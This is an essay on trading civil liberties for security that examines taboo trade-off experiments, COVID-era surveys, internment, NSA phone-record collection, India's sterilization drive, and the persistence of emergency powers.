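Between 1991 and 1994, Tetlock and colleagues recruited 127 students from campus political groups and identified 90 whose views were clearly libertarian, conservative, liberal or Marxist. The students judged five routine purchases, such as food, a house and a lawyer's services, and nine taboo ones, including votes, organs for transplant, the right to adopt an orphan, and a substitute to serve one's jail sentence. The researchers measured outrage by combining the students' anger, their harsh opinions of anyone who would permit the deal, and their wish to punish such people. Outrage averaged 4.48 out of 7 for the taboo deals and 2.68 for the routine ones.

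Libertarians hardly minded the taboo deals, while Marxists disliked even some of the routine ones. Liberals objected more than conservatives to paying for doctors and lawyers. Everyone judged the same deals, so the level of outrage depended heavily on each group's existing beliefs.

The researchers also predicted that just thinking about a taboo deal would make people feel tainted and want to reaffirm their values, which they call moral cleansing. They asked the students how willing they were to campaign against a fictitious ballot measure to legalize the sale of adoption rights. Liberals who had first read the list of deals averaged 5.68 out of 7, compared with 4.35 for those who had not. Conservatives showed a similar difference, but libertarians and Marxists did not. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the list may simply have convinced some students that the threat was real, in which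 case they were responding to that threat rather than to feeling tainted.

### Condemned for thinking

In a second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, who runs health care management at a hospital. In the taboo version, he can spend $1 million on a liver transplant for five-year-old Johnny or on things like better equipment and higher salaries to attract good doctors. In the tragic version, he has one liver and must choose between Johnny and an equally sick six-year-old boy. Some participants read that Robert found the decision easy and made it quickly, while others read that he found it very difficult and made it only after much thought. The table shows the average outrage at Robert on a scale from 1 to 7.

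| What Robert chose | Easy, quick decision | Difficult, slow decision |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny over the money | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| The money over Johnny | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| One boy over the other | 4.37 | 3.18 |

When Robert paid for the transplant, people were more than twice as outraged if he had thought about it for a long time, even though the child got his liver either way. They were less outraged by long thought when he had to choose between two boys. Tetlock and colleagues infer that people see hesitation over a tragic choice as a sign of respect, but hesitation over a taboo one as a sign of bad character. Anscombe reacted in much the same way to anyone who treats the execution of an innocent man as an open question.

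The effect is large, but "outrage" is a strong word for it. A score of 3.43 is below the middle of the scale and close to the score for the version in which Robert agonized over two boys. The descriptions also combined difficulty with slowness, so the experiment can't show which one bothered people. People might not have objected to an official who found the answer obvious but spent a month checking the figures.

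Participants who read about a slow taboo decision were especially willing to volunteer for an organ donation campaign, and about equally so whether or not Johnny got his transplant. The researchers suggest that a slow decision to save him left people uneasy because the next decision might go the other way.

These participants were judging somebody else, but in an experiment at the University of Zurich, 84 students chose for themselves. One taboo choice was between protecting a village from floods and improving the look of its square. In the tragic version, the alternative to flood protection was a training project for unemployed teenagers. A routine choice was between a higher salary and longer holidays. On a seven-point scale of difficulty, the students rated the taboo choices easiest (2.34), the routine one slightly harder (2.89) and the tragic ones much harder (5.25). The taboo choices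 upset them slightly more than the routine one did, and the tragic choices upset them most. In a second experiment, with 130 students, the order of difficulty was the same, but the taboo choices were not clearly more upsetting than the routine one.

A sacred value may therefore make a decision easier by ruling out one option at once. But the taboo choices in Zurich were lopsided, because hardly anyone would prefer a prettier square to flood protection, even if they didn't hold safety sacred. The tragic choices are a better guide to how an official would feel when weighing privacy against preventing a plague.

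### The same trade in different words

Robert's million dollars would have bought equipment and attracted good doctors, who would presumably have saved other patients. If the researchers had described one of those patients, the choice would have looked tragic, even though the money and the transplant would have been the same.

Redescriptions of this kind can change people's minds. In a 2003 article, Tetlock reported that many opponents of a market in human organs softened their opposition once they were convinced that it was the only way to save people who would otherwise die, and that the poor would get help to buy organs and protection from selling their own in desperation. Presented like this, the deal set one person's life against another person's dignity, rather than money against the body.

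Adding money to a deal can increase opposition to it. In 2007 Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues described hypothetical peace agreements to Israeli settlers and to Palestinians. Among those who regarded the land, or the refugees' right of return, as sacred, adding money to the deal increased anger and support for violence. Both decreased if the other side also gave up something it held sacred. The terms of the deals differed, so these reactions were not just an effect of wording.

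A new description of a trade-off can inform people or mislead them. Saying that a hospital would use the money to save other children corrects an omission if it is true. But if the hospital would spend the money on a new lobby, the claim is false, and public acceptance based on it does nothing to justify the decision. The word "security" is particularly easy to misuse because almost any measure can be described as saving lives, and the public often cannot check.

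### Giving up liberties during COVID-19

The participants in these experiments were in no danger themselves. For *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (2023), Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues collected about 550,000 survey responses from people in 15 countries who were in danger from the pandemic. They surveyed about 1,000 people a week in 13 of the countries from the end of March 2020 to January 2021, though they started later in Sweden. They also gave a longer survey to 13,352 people in seven countries in March and April 2020.

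The researchers mainly asked whether people would sacrifice their own rights and freedoms in such a crisis for the health and well-being of society. They counted anyone who answered 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10 as willing. At the start of the pandemic, 77 per cent were willing on average, ranging from 42 per cent in Japan to 83 per cent in China. Fewer were willing to limit particular rights. Over the whole weekly survey, about 57 per cent were willing to relax privacy protections, and about the same share would have suspended democratic procedures.

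The poorest quarter of respondents were 14 percentage points less willing to give up rights than the richest quarter. Black Americans were 8 points less willing than white Americans, although the disease hit Black communities especially hard. Alsan and colleagues connect this gap with a long struggle for equal rights. South Koreans who had left the North during the Korean War, or who had close relatives who did, were also less willing. As in Viscusi and Zeckhauser's survey on profiling, the average does not show these differences. The surveys reached too few people on very low incomes, though reweighting to correct for this barely changed the results.

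Frightened people were more willing to give up rights, but they may have differed from calmer people in other ways. To isolate the effect of fear, the researchers used weekly changes in local deaths from COVID-19, which made people more worried about their health and their hospitals. They estimated that an increase in worry of one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average respondent and one more worried than five in six of the others, had these effects:

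- 10.5 percentage points more people would sacrifice their own rights.
- 12.9 points more would relax privacy protections.
- 17.4 points more would let the government control the media.
- 22.9 points more would suspend democratic procedures.

They also ran an experiment in six of the countries. Half of the respondents learned how exponential spread works and how it can overwhelm hospitals. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in worry again had large effects, raising the share of people who would sacrifice their own rights by 16 percentage points and the share interested in a contact-tracing app by 22 points.

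The information raised worry by only about 0.13 of a standard deviation, so it increased the share of people willing to sacrifice their rights by about 2 points (0.13 × 16). A rise of one standard deviation in local deaths, measured on a logarithmic scale, increased that share by less than 1 point. The larger figures above may be right, but they are estimates of the effect of much greater fear than either the information or the deaths caused.

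Respondents to the longer survey also said how many lives a policy must save, out of every 100 that would otherwise be lost, to win their support. The average was 49 for tracking infected people's phones and 55 for tracking everyone's. An increase of one standard deviation in worry lowered the second figure by about 14. This supports the objection that Cook's survey-based thresholds would fall when people are afraid.

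Fear does not always distort judgment, however. Alsan and colleagues suppose that a person gives up a liberty when the risk they perceive, R, exceeds the level they will tolerate, c. People usually underestimate exponential growth, so someone who learns how it works may raise R to a more accurate level without changing c. If fear lowers c, the person has come to value liberty less. The researchers did not try to separate these two effects. Even the fall in the number of lives per hundred doesn't show whether R or c changed, because a person who expects more deaths overall will see more lives in every percentage point.

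They conclude that many citizens do not treat civil liberties as sacred, but the evidence does not establish this. People were asked to choose between rights and the health of the whole society, and they can hold both values sacred and still make a tragic choice between them. A better test would be to ask the same people whether they would give up their privacy for a tax cut.

### The verdicts on *Terror*

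In Ferdinand von Schirach's play *Terror* (2015), terrorists hijack an airliner with 164 people on board and steer it towards a stadium holding 70,000. Lars Koch, an air force pilot, disobeys orders and shoots it down. The play is his trial for murder, and the audience votes on the verdict.

*Ferdinand von Schirach* (Schulze Zurmussen, 2026) reports that the project's website had counted 603,129 theatregoers at 123 theatres in 32 countries by November 2025. In Germany, more than 60 per cent of theatregoers sided with Koch, the pilot. In an earlier worldwide count, reported in Lyric Hammersmith's *Guilty. Not Guilty. What’s already been decided…*, 201,705 of 330,861 people, or 61 per cent, voted to acquit him. About two in five voted to convict, although he had saved more than 400 people for each one he killed. Von Schirach told The Theatre Times that he was surprised so many people accepted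 the prosecutor's complex arguments.

Each audience decides by majority, so the share of acquittals is much higher than the share of votes to acquit. HuffPost's *Individualism At Play In Terror* reports an early figure of acquittals in 91.6 per cent of 968 performances. If each member of a 300-person audience had an independent 61 per cent chance of voting to acquit, the audience would convict Koch less than once in 10,000 performances. Real audiences convicted him about once in twelve, so the audiences, or the productions they saw, must have differed a good deal.

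None of these audiences is a representative sample of the public. People who buy tickets to a play about law and terrorism are unlikely to be typical, and a reviewer for WhatsOnStage thought them probably less diverse than a jury. After German television broadcast a film of the play in 2016, nearly 90 per cent of the viewers who voted chose acquittal. Erasmus Magazine's *Is murder acceptable for the greater good?* reports a poll in which 79 per cent of students who saw the film chose acquittal. These groups also chose to watch and vote, and the difference between the theatre and television votes is a reason not to treat either figure as the public's opinion.

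A vote to acquit is also ambiguous. The judge in the play allows only two verdicts and rules out a conviction followed by a pardon. Schulze Zurmussen points out that the play never explains the legal difference between justifying an act and excusing the person who did it. So someone who thinks Koch wronged the passengers but does not belong in prison would vote the same way as someone who thinks he did right. Kramer takes the first view of Melvin, whom he would acquit despite thinking he acted wrongly.

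Votes to convict are ambiguous too. Some of the students voted guilty because they thought a German court would, since the country's Constitutional Court had struck down a law permitting such shootings. Štepáníková warns in *Terror* (2021), an article named after the play, that mentioning this real ruling on stage blurs the line between fiction and law. Koch also argues that the passengers had only minutes left to live. A voter who found this decisive might refuse to kill 164 people who would otherwise survive.

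### Is the taboo worth keeping?

Public willingness to give up a right does not make it permissible to take that right away. If most citizens would let the police track a minority's phones, the minority would still have a legitimate complaint. Public outrage does not prove that a trade is wrong, either. Many Americans in the early nineteenth century condemned life insurance for putting a price on death, but most Americans today see nothing wrong with it. Strong feelings may still be a reason to reconsider a trade, since people sometimes react to a harm that a calculation has left out.

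A taboo can be useful even if the feelings behind it prove nothing. It makes abuse risky for officials, who can damage their reputations by proposing something forbidden, and it works before any court has heard a case. The students in the first experiment tended to want to punish people who tolerated taboo deals as well as those who made them, and this kind of reaction makes it harder for colleagues to ignore abuse. The memorandum that narrowed the legal definition of torture shows the strength and limits of this protection. The taboo did not stop government lawyers from writing it in secret, but the Justice Department withdrew it within weeks of the leak in 2004.

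The same pressure can prevent deliberation that a society needs. If people condemn officials for hesitating, officials are safest deciding quickly or deliberating in private. A health ministry might then never study whether a brief quarantine would save more people than it harmed. Enemies can also exploit a taboo. Koch argues that if terrorists know a state will never shoot down a plane carrying innocent passengers, they will always use such passengers as shields.

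A taboo also seems to distort people's view of the facts in some cases but not others. In another experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, students read about an insurance executive deciding whether to sell policies in towns with a high risk of fires and burglaries. When the towns were mostly Black, racially liberal students were especially opposed to charging residents more. They said the company should not use the risk figures even if they were true, but they were no more likely than other students to call the figures false. In a different experiment, the researchers asked whether the life of Jesus could have gone another way, for instance if he had not chosen Judas as a disciple. Christian fundamentalists found such suggestions much less plausible than other students did, though they accepted the same reasoning about ordinary people. People who only object to using a risk figure can still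 estimate the danger correctly, but a government whose experts found a possibility implausible because it was taboo could misjudge what an epidemic, or its own police, might do.

The taboo is therefore easiest to defend for torture, where officials are often tempted and the perfect case almost never occurs. It is harder to defend for research on pathogens or laboratory monitoring, because nobody can tell which limits are needed without comparing them. People seem willing to allow such comparisons if officials are open about what would be lost on each side, since they thought better of Robert when he agonized over the two boys. But they had only a description of his anguish, and a minister who knows that the public respects painful decisions can easily claim to have agonized too.

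## Who bears the loss, and does it buy the safety promised?

A minister may agonize over a limit and still impose it on people who gain nothing from it, or find out later that it protected nobody. Jeremy Waldron, who defended the torture ban as a legal archetype, thinks that talk of "balancing" liberty against security hides both possibilities. He argued this in a 2003 essay on the image of balance, when American officials were calling for a new balance after the September 2001 attacks. The dangers in this section range from terrorist attacks that kill thousands to epidemics and famines that could kill much of a population.

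### Whose liberty, whose safety?

*Torture, Terror, and Trade-Offs* (Waldron, 2010) separates trade-offs within one life from trade-offs between people. A driver who has to wear a seat belt gives up a little freedom and is safer herself. But suppose a passenger complains about some Muslim men praying before a flight, and the airline removes them. The passenger may be slightly safer, or at least feel safer, but only the men lose liberty. Like Dworkin, Waldron thinks rights exist to restrict such trades, by guaranteeing individuals and minorities a limit on what others may ask them to sacrifice.

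People who lose liberty to a security policy may lose safety too. In July 2005 London police shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian electrician whom they had mistaken for a terrorist. In 2002 American officials sent Maher Arar, an innocent Canadian engineer, to Syria, where the authorities held him for a year and beat him with an electrical cable. Waldron points out that such people have lost the protection from violence that everybody else wants from a security policy.

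Waldron argues that a growing danger is not enough to justify cutting back rights, because anyone committed to a right has already agreed to forgo some safety for it. Courts that acquit whenever there is reasonable doubt know that some of the people they release will commit further crimes. If those crimes become more serious, the rule leads to more harm, but anyone who wants to change it must still show that the harm is too great. Waldron accepts that a very great increase in danger may justify rethinking some liberties, but he denies that it puts every right in question, because lawmakers made some rights absolute in anticipation of panic. He gives no figure for a "very great" increase, so he faces much the same difficulty as Moore and other threshold deontologists.

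Waldron also suspects that many limits are symbolic. Sagar (2009), in *Who Holds the Balance?*, reports Waldron's view that after an attack people want to see the government do something "striking and unusual". In 2003 Waldron held that a government may not restrict liberty merely to soothe an outraged public, and that supporters of a limit must show it would make people substantially safer.

In his later work *Safety and security*, Waldron complicates this by counting freedom from fear as part of security, because people who live in dread cannot make plans or enjoy what they have. On this view, even a measure that only comforts people gives them something of value. But he asks what should happen if frightened citizens would calm down only once the state had locked up every young Muslim man in their cities. Those men would lose their liberty because other people had misjudged the risk. A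 government can often reduce unfounded fear by correcting the mistake, without taking away anyone's liberty. Comfort that depends on a useless measure is also unlikely to survive the next attack.

### Must more safety cost liberty?

The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defend trading liberty for security in their 2007 book, *Terror in the Balance*. They borrow the idea of a frontier from economics. An airport with badly trained screeners can find more weapons by training them better, without searching anyone more thoroughly. Once it has made every such improvement, it has reached the frontier and can increase security only by searching more people or searching them more intrusively. After an event like the 2001 attacks, they argue, a rational government gives up some liberty for security, much as Viscusi and Zeckhauser's graph suggested.

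Posner and Vermeule think it plausible that advanced democracies rarely overlook security improvements that don't reduce liberty. Macdonald considers this much too optimistic in *The Unbalanced Imagery of Anti-Terrorism Policy* (2009). As many as nine million shipping containers entered the United States in 2004, and about 95 per cent of containers went uninspected. A programme to improve cargo security had accepted 5,000 companies but had checked only 597 of them. More inspections would have cost money and delayed freight, but would hardly have affected civil liberties.

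Macdonald also describes a government that restricted liberty for no gain in safety. After September 2001, the British Parliament let the government detain foreign terrorism suspects, but not British ones, indefinitely without trial. In December 2004 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled against the policy. Baroness Hale reasoned that if the government did not need to lock up British suspects, it could not need to lock up foreign ones.

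Vermeule (2014) replies in *Security and Liberty* that examples like these are consistent with the trade-off thesis, which concerns only what happens at the frontier. He is right, but this makes the thesis much less useful to a government. A minister who wants a new police power must first show that the country has reached the frontier. Premise 3 of the argument from new dangers, that no milder measure would do, requires almost the same proof.

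Like any total, the frontier also doesn't show who bears the loss, so a policy could lie exactly on it at a small minority's expense. In *Emergencies and Democratic Failure*, Posner and Vermeule (2005) argue that emergencies make democracies no more likely to fail minorities, and make courts less able to correct such failures. Even if the first claim is true, it is not very reassuring, because a minority that loses in an emergency may go to prison, rather than get a worse road or a smaller grant as it might after losing an ordinary political dispute.

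### Safety as a precondition

*How Terrorism Upsets Liberty* (Meisels 2005) rejects the image of balance for a different reason. In classical social contract theory, people create a state to protect them from one another. Personal safety is therefore a prerequisite of liberty, and in Meisels's view we cannot balance liberty against its own prerequisite. Mittiga relies on a similar idea when he puts safety at the foundation of legitimacy. Meisels does not conclude that governments may do as they like, and in a later book on terrorism she opposed those who would tolerate any reduction in civil liberties in exchange for greater security.

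Waldron answers that a necessary condition does not automatically deserve absolute priority. He would have to begin astronaut training if he were ever to visit the moon, but since he will never go, the training is pointless. In the same way, safety is no help to people's rights if the state never lets them exercise those rights. And if safety matters because it lets people enjoy their rights, it would be perverse to spend everything on safety and nothing on the rights. (He grants that people also value survival for itself, and cling to life when they have little freedom left.)

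Meisels's precondition argument is strongest when a danger would destroy public order altogether, and weak as a defence of each additional precaution. People cannot hold a public meeting in a city where gunmen fire on crowds, so restoring order there makes a liberty possible. Cutting a citizen's annual risk of dying in an attack from one in a million to one in two million may be worthwhile, but it does not make any new liberty possible.

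### The internment of Japanese Americans

After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, American officials feared that people of Japanese descent on the West Coast would spy, commit sabotage or help an invasion. In February 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt authorized the army to remove them. The government confined about 120,000 people in camps without charge, roughly two-thirds of them American citizens. The reasoning of General John DeWitt, the commander on the coast, allowed no evidence to count in the detainees' favour, because he treated the absence of any sabotage so far as a "disturbing and confirming indication" that it would come.

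A federal commission that reviewed the internment in the early 1980s found no documented act of espionage or sabotage by a Japanese American or a resident Japanese citizen on the West Coast. Hawaii provides a test of whether the camps prevented such acts. It was closer to Japan and had already been attacked, and more than a third of its population was of Japanese descent. The authorities there interned fewer than 2,000 of these residents, around one in a hundred, and Hawaii had no sabotage either. The comparison is imperfect because everyone in Hawaii lived under martial law until 1944, with curfews and military courts. But it shows that the authorities could protect a more exposed place without imprisoning a whole ethnic group.

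The Yale law professor Eugene Rostow wrote in 1945 that the circumstances of the war in no way required or justified the policy. The legal historian Mark Tushnet, who quotes Rostow, notes that this criticism has since become the common wisdom.

Internment also tests what Posner and Vermeule say about minorities. *Democratic Failure and Emergencies*, a case study in the Virginia Law Review, disputes the view that internment resulted only from peacetime attitudes and rational concerns about security. Some white farmers on the coast had long wanted to be rid of their Japanese competitors, and in 1942 an official of a vegetable growers' association in Salinas, California, admitted that its members' motives were selfish. Posner and Vermeule could reply that this hostility was not new, since California had barred Japanese immigrants from owning farmland in 1913. But the growers could not have had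 their competitors imprisoned in peacetime, and in the emergency they got what they wanted. Posner and Vermeule's doubts about judges are better supported, because the Supreme Court upheld the removal in *Korematsu v. United States* in 1944.

In 1988 Congress apologized and awarded $20,000 to each surviving detainee. Many of those owed the money had already died.

### A record of nearly every call

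In the years after 2001, the US National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of nearly every American telephone call to guard against another attack on the scale of September 2001. The records gave the numbers, time and length of each call, but not what anyone said. The agency kept them in a database that trained analysts could search for counterterrorism, according to a report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. An analyst would enter a suspect's number, then look at the numbers in contact with it, the contacts of those numbers, and their contacts. If each person had 75 contacts and none overlapped, a single search would reach more than 420,000 people at the third step (75 × 75 × 75).

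Almost everybody who used a telephone bore this loss, so Waldron's complaint about minorities applies much less than it does to internment, but his demand for evidence of greater safety applies in full. In January 2014 the oversight board, an independent agency whose members had received classified briefings, reported that it could not identify one threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation (Los Angeles Times, *Advisory panel calls for end to bulk collection of U.S. phone records*, 2014). The nearest to a success was the case of a San Diego taxi driver who had sent about $8,500 to a Somali militant group, and the board thought the FBI might have found him without them.

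The ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective* reports that the board split three to two. The dissenters thought the majority had measured the benefits too narrowly, since the records might help after a future attack, for example by quickly showing whether the attackers had accomplices in the country.

This argument has some merit, because a lack of successes is weak evidence against a measure meant for rare events. If the records had a 10 per cent chance each year of stopping a major attack, the chance of seven years passing without a success would still be about 48 per cent (0.9 to the power of seven). But the board was looking for any case in which the records had made a concrete difference to a threat investigation, and such cases should be far more common than foiled attacks. If supporters rely on a benefit too rare to have shown up so far, they need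 some other evidence for it. Their argument also includes no test for when to stop collecting.

Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015 and set up a narrower programme in which telephone companies kept the records and the NSA requested those connected with a suspect. The new programme did little better. *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report* (Setzer, 2020) describes the board's finding that the programme contributed to 15 intelligence reports between 2015 and 2019. Only two gave the FBI information it did not already have. The FBI looked into a person named in one of them and took no further action, and the other led to the programme's only significant investigation. The programme cost about $100 million, and the NSA stopped using it in 2019.

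David Medine, the board's chairman, told Congress in 2014 that the board's job was to see that counterterrorism was "balanced" with privacy and civil liberties (*Statement of David Medine*). The board hardly needed to weigh them in this case because it had found so little benefit from the programme. In Posner and Vermeule's terms, the programme was well below the frontier, so ending it could increase privacy with almost no loss of security. They assume that democracies rarely overlook such opportunities, which is hard to reconcile with the United States overlooking this one for years.

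Secrecy helps explain the delay. Sagar imagines a country whose government announces a curfew because a neighbour is planning to invade. To judge the curfew, citizens need to know how likely the invasion is and whether the curfew would help stop it. The government refuses to tell them, because the answers would reveal its sources and plans. Americans were in a worse position, because until Edward Snowden leaked a court order in June 2013 they did not know the bulk collection existed. Officials then credited the NSA's surveillance with helping to disrupt 54 terrorist schemes. When senators questioned the agency's director, he conceded that the telephone records had been crucial in only one or two.

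### The freedom to breed

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in *The Tragedy of the Commons* that the danger came from ordinary people having children. He asked readers to picture a pasture open to everyone. Suppose ten herdsmen share it, and each extra cow earns its owner $100 but does $150 of damage to the grass. The owner bears only a tenth of the damage, $15, and so gains $85. If all ten add a cow, they earn $1,000 and destroy $1,500 worth of grass.

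Hardin thought parents in a welfare state were in the same position as the herdsmen, because everyone helped to feed their children. He expected appeals to conscience to fail, since people who ignored them would have more children than people who listened. He concluded that the freedom to breed was "intolerable" and called for "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". His examples of acceptable coercion included taxes and parking fines, and he did not propose forced sterilization. But coercion is not mutual if the majority agrees to it and arranges for other people to bear it.

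India's government saw population growth as a danger independently of Hardin, and it had offered voluntary sterilization for years. In June 1975 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a national emergency, suspended many civil liberties and jailed opponents. Her son Sanjay, who held no government office, then promoted a sterilization drive. States gave officials quotas. Some withheld pay from teachers who failed to bring in enough people, and others made rations or licences depend on a sterilization certificate. In November 1976 police surrounded Uttawar, a largely Muslim village in Haryana, and took away hundreds of men. Doctors then sterilized many of them.

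Doctors in India performed more than eight million sterilizations in the year to March 1977, about six times the number two years earlier. Three-quarters of the patients were men. Poor people were the least able to refuse, and Muslims and lower-caste people were especially exposed to pressure. An official inquiry later counted more than 1,700 deaths linked to the operations. The loss therefore fell largely on people with little say in the policy, and for most of them it was permanent.

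India's sterilization drive provided very little of the promised safety. It produced about 11 million operations in two years. If each one prevented one birth, which is only a guess, the population of about 620 million was less than 2 per cent smaller than it would otherwise have been. The drive also turned people against family planning. Voters removed Indira Gandhi from office in March 1977, and the number of sterilizations fell below one million the following year.

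Forecasts of famine had made drastic measures seem reasonable. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. A year earlier, William and Paul Paddock, an agronomist and a diplomat, had advised the United States to stop sending food to India because they considered the country beyond saving. Famines in the 1970s, notably in Ethiopia, Bangladesh and Cambodia, killed a few million people, and war or bad government did much to cause them. As Indian farmers planted new high-yielding varieties, the country's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. It now exceeds 100 million.

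A defender of coercion could fairly say that nobody in 1968 could count on those harvests, but that does not show that force was necessary. Amartya Sen compared China, which enforced its one-child policy from about 1980, with the Indian state of Kerala, which relied on schooling, health care and voluntary contraception. Between 1979 and 1991, the average number of children per woman fell from 2.8 to 2.0 in China and from 3.0 to 1.8 in Kerala. Across India, the average has fallen from about five in the mid-1970s to about two, without another drive like Sanjay Gandhi's. So even if the danger had been as great as Ehrlich believed, a milder measure was available that worked at least as well.

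### Two limits that saved lives

Other limits have protected people. In November 1918 the steamship *Talune* brought pandemic influenza to Western Samoa, where the New Zealand administration let passengers land. About 8,500 people died within a few months, more than a fifth of the population. Nearby American Samoa recorded no influenza deaths. Its naval governor, John Poyer, had imposed a strict quarantine on arriving ships, and Samoans patrolled the shore to turn boats away.

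The islands had similar people, climates and ways of life, so the quarantine very probably explains why their death rates differed. American Samoa had around 8,000 inhabitants, and roughly 1,700 of them would have died at its neighbour's death rate. The quarantine restricted travel and trade for everyone there, but it also protected the people who gave up those freedoms. This is close to the seat-belt case, although the governor was an American officer whom no Samoan had elected.

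Few governments can close themselves off so completely, but a spreadsheet error in England in 2020 provided unusually good evidence about a more common limit. Contact tracers telephoned people with COVID-19, asked whom they had been near, and told those contacts to stay at home for 14 days. From 28 September, people who disobeyed could be fined. Between 25 September and 2 October, officials lost 15,841 cases from the tracing system because a spreadsheet had run out of rows, so tracers reached these people and their contacts late.

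Chance largely determined how many cases went missing in each area, so the economists Thiemo Fetzer and Thomas Graeber could compare areas that had lost many cases with similar areas that had lost few. They estimated that the delay led to more than 125,000 additional infections and over 1,500 additional deaths. That is about one death for every ten or eleven missing cases, counting everyone further along the chain of infection. The estimate would be too high if the areas that lost the most cases were already heading for faster outbreaks, but they had not been doing worse beforehand.

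English contact tracers and NSA analysts both followed chains of contacts, but with very different results. Someone who has spent an evening with an infectious person has a substantial chance of carrying the virus, whereas a terrorism suspect's phone contacts are most likely relatives, colleagues or pizza shops. The tracers also stopped at people who had recently been close to a known case, while the NSA stored everyone's records in advance.

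Isolation is still a trade-off between people, because a contact stays at home mainly for the benefit of others. Unlike removing Muslim passengers from a plane, it applies the same rule to every contact, and anyone might be the next one. But the burden was unequal, because an office worker could often work from home, while a cleaner might lose two weeks' wages. From the end of September the government offered £500 to people on low incomes who could not work while isolating, which moved part of the cost to the taxpayers those people were protecting.

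## Do emergency limits end when the emergency ends?

England ended the legal duty to isolate for COVID-19 on 24 February 2022, about seventeen months after it began fining people who disobeyed. The virus was still spreading widely, so this limit ended before the danger did. Many critics of emergency powers expect the opposite. They describe a ratchet, in which each crisis brings new limits and only some of them are lifted afterwards. If the critics are right, anyone asked to accept a limit should consider the years it may last after the danger as well as the years during it. Most of the emergencies on record are wars, attacks and epidemics far smaller than the catastrophes Joy and Bostrom fear, but they show how governments use emergency powers.

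### Why a limit might outlast its reason

The economic historian Robert Higgs gave the best-known account of the ratchet in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He argued that a government grows quickly in a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but stays larger than it would have been without the crisis. The Independent Institute, which publishes the book, says the US government was, by conventional measures, three to six times as large in the 1980s as in 1900. Higgs attributed much of this growth to the world wars and the Great Depression.

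Higgs thought governments hide the cost of a crisis by giving orders instead of paying. Conscription, for example, provides soldiers without the wages that would attract volunteers, so taxpayers never see the full cost. People who live through the crisis also come to regard such orders as normal, and the laws remain in force after it ends. Econlib's *Government Growth* gives the example of New York City's rent controls, which date from the Second World War.

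A government can use a dormant law for a new purpose. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to restrict commerce with Germany and its allies. In March 1933 Franklin Roosevelt used it to close every bank in the country, though the United States was at peace.

Officials also have more to fear from lifting a precaution than from keeping it, because they could lose their jobs if an attack soon followed but are unlikely to lose them for keeping a useless rule. In December 2001 a passenger tried to blow up an airliner with explosives hidden in his shoes. From 2006 the United States made nearly all passengers take off their shoes at airports, and it dropped the general rule only in July 2025.

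The agencies that governments build in a crisis may matter more than the formal powers, which a legislature can repeal quickly. Security agencies are harder to dismantle because they have staff, equipment and budgets to defend. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* considers three ways terrorism could weaken a democracy: emergency powers, a larger apparatus of repression, and a populist politics hostile to opponents. It tentatively concludes that the last two are more likely.

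The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben makes a much broader claim in *State of Exception* (published in English in 2005). He argues that the state of exception, in which a government suspends the law to save the legal order, has become a normal way of governing since the First World War. He cites the decree of 28 February 1933 that suspended civil liberties in Germany. Hitler's government never repealed it, so the exception lasted twelve years.

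Nazi Germany shows that an exception can become permanent, but not that exceptions generally do. Italy, Agamben's own country, is a counterexample. In February 2020 he called its first measures against COVID-19 irrational and unfounded, and suggested that an epidemic was an ideal pretext for new exceptional powers. The disease killed more than 150,000 people in Italy over the next two years, and the government let its state of emergency expire on 31 March 2022. Agamben's theory treats Hitler's decree and an Italian quarantine as examples of one trend, so it does little to help citizens predict which limits will last.

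### Identity cards and house searches

Britain issued identity cards to everyone in September 1939, for conscription, security and rationing. It kept the cards after the war, and 39 government agencies were using the register behind them by 1950. The police had also begun to ask for cards routinely. In December 1950 a constable stopped a motorist named Clarence Willcock and demanded his card, which Willcock refused to produce. The High Court upheld his conviction the following year, but the Lord Chief Justice criticized the police for using a wartime security law in this way. The government scrapped the cards in February 1952.

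This case supports both sides. The cards lasted almost seven years after the war and acquired dozens of uses that Parliament had not intended, as the ratchet theory predicts. But they did end, even though food rationing, one of their original purposes, continued for another two years.

France kept some of its emergency limits after the emergency ended. After terrorists killed 130 people in Paris in November 2015, the government declared a state of emergency that let officials search homes and put suspects under house arrest without a judge's prior approval. Within weeks it had used house arrest to keep about two dozen environmental activists away from protests at the Paris climate summit. Parliament extended the emergency six times, and it ended on 1 November 2017. By then Parliament had written milder versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law. Officials now needed a judge's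 permission to search a home, and could confine a suspect to a town but not to a house. Parliament adopted these powers as a trial until the end of 2020, extended the trial, and made them permanent in 2021.

Terrorists killed people in France every year from 2015 to 2020, so a defender of the French law would say that the danger had not ended either. This makes the law a weaker example of a limit outlasting its reason than the identity cards were. It also shows that an emergency may officially end while both the danger and the limits continue.

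Limits probably end sooner when more voters notice them. Nearly every British adult carried a card, and anyone in England might have had to isolate, so many voters wanted these limits to end. The French powers affect a few thousand suspects whom most voters will never meet. The shoe rule is an exception, since it lasted nineteen years even though millions of travellers disliked it. But going without shoes for a few seconds is a minor inconvenience, and hardly anybody votes on it.

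### Does the ratchet have a mechanism?

In *Accommodating Emergencies*, Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule (2003) object that the theory does not explain what would let powers rise and then stop them from falling, and that it assumes people who consent to new powers in an emergency do not foresee that the powers will last. They think long-term changes in technology and population explain the growth of executive power better than a series of crises does. They add that supporters of the theory overlook trends in the other direction, such as the expansion of individual rights.

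The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in Econlib (2014), makes a similar point about Higgs. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression, yet it has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. Many Western governments were also already growing before 1914. This is good evidence that a state can grow without a crisis. It is weaker evidence about liberty, because a large welfare state can exist without restricting privacy or free speech.

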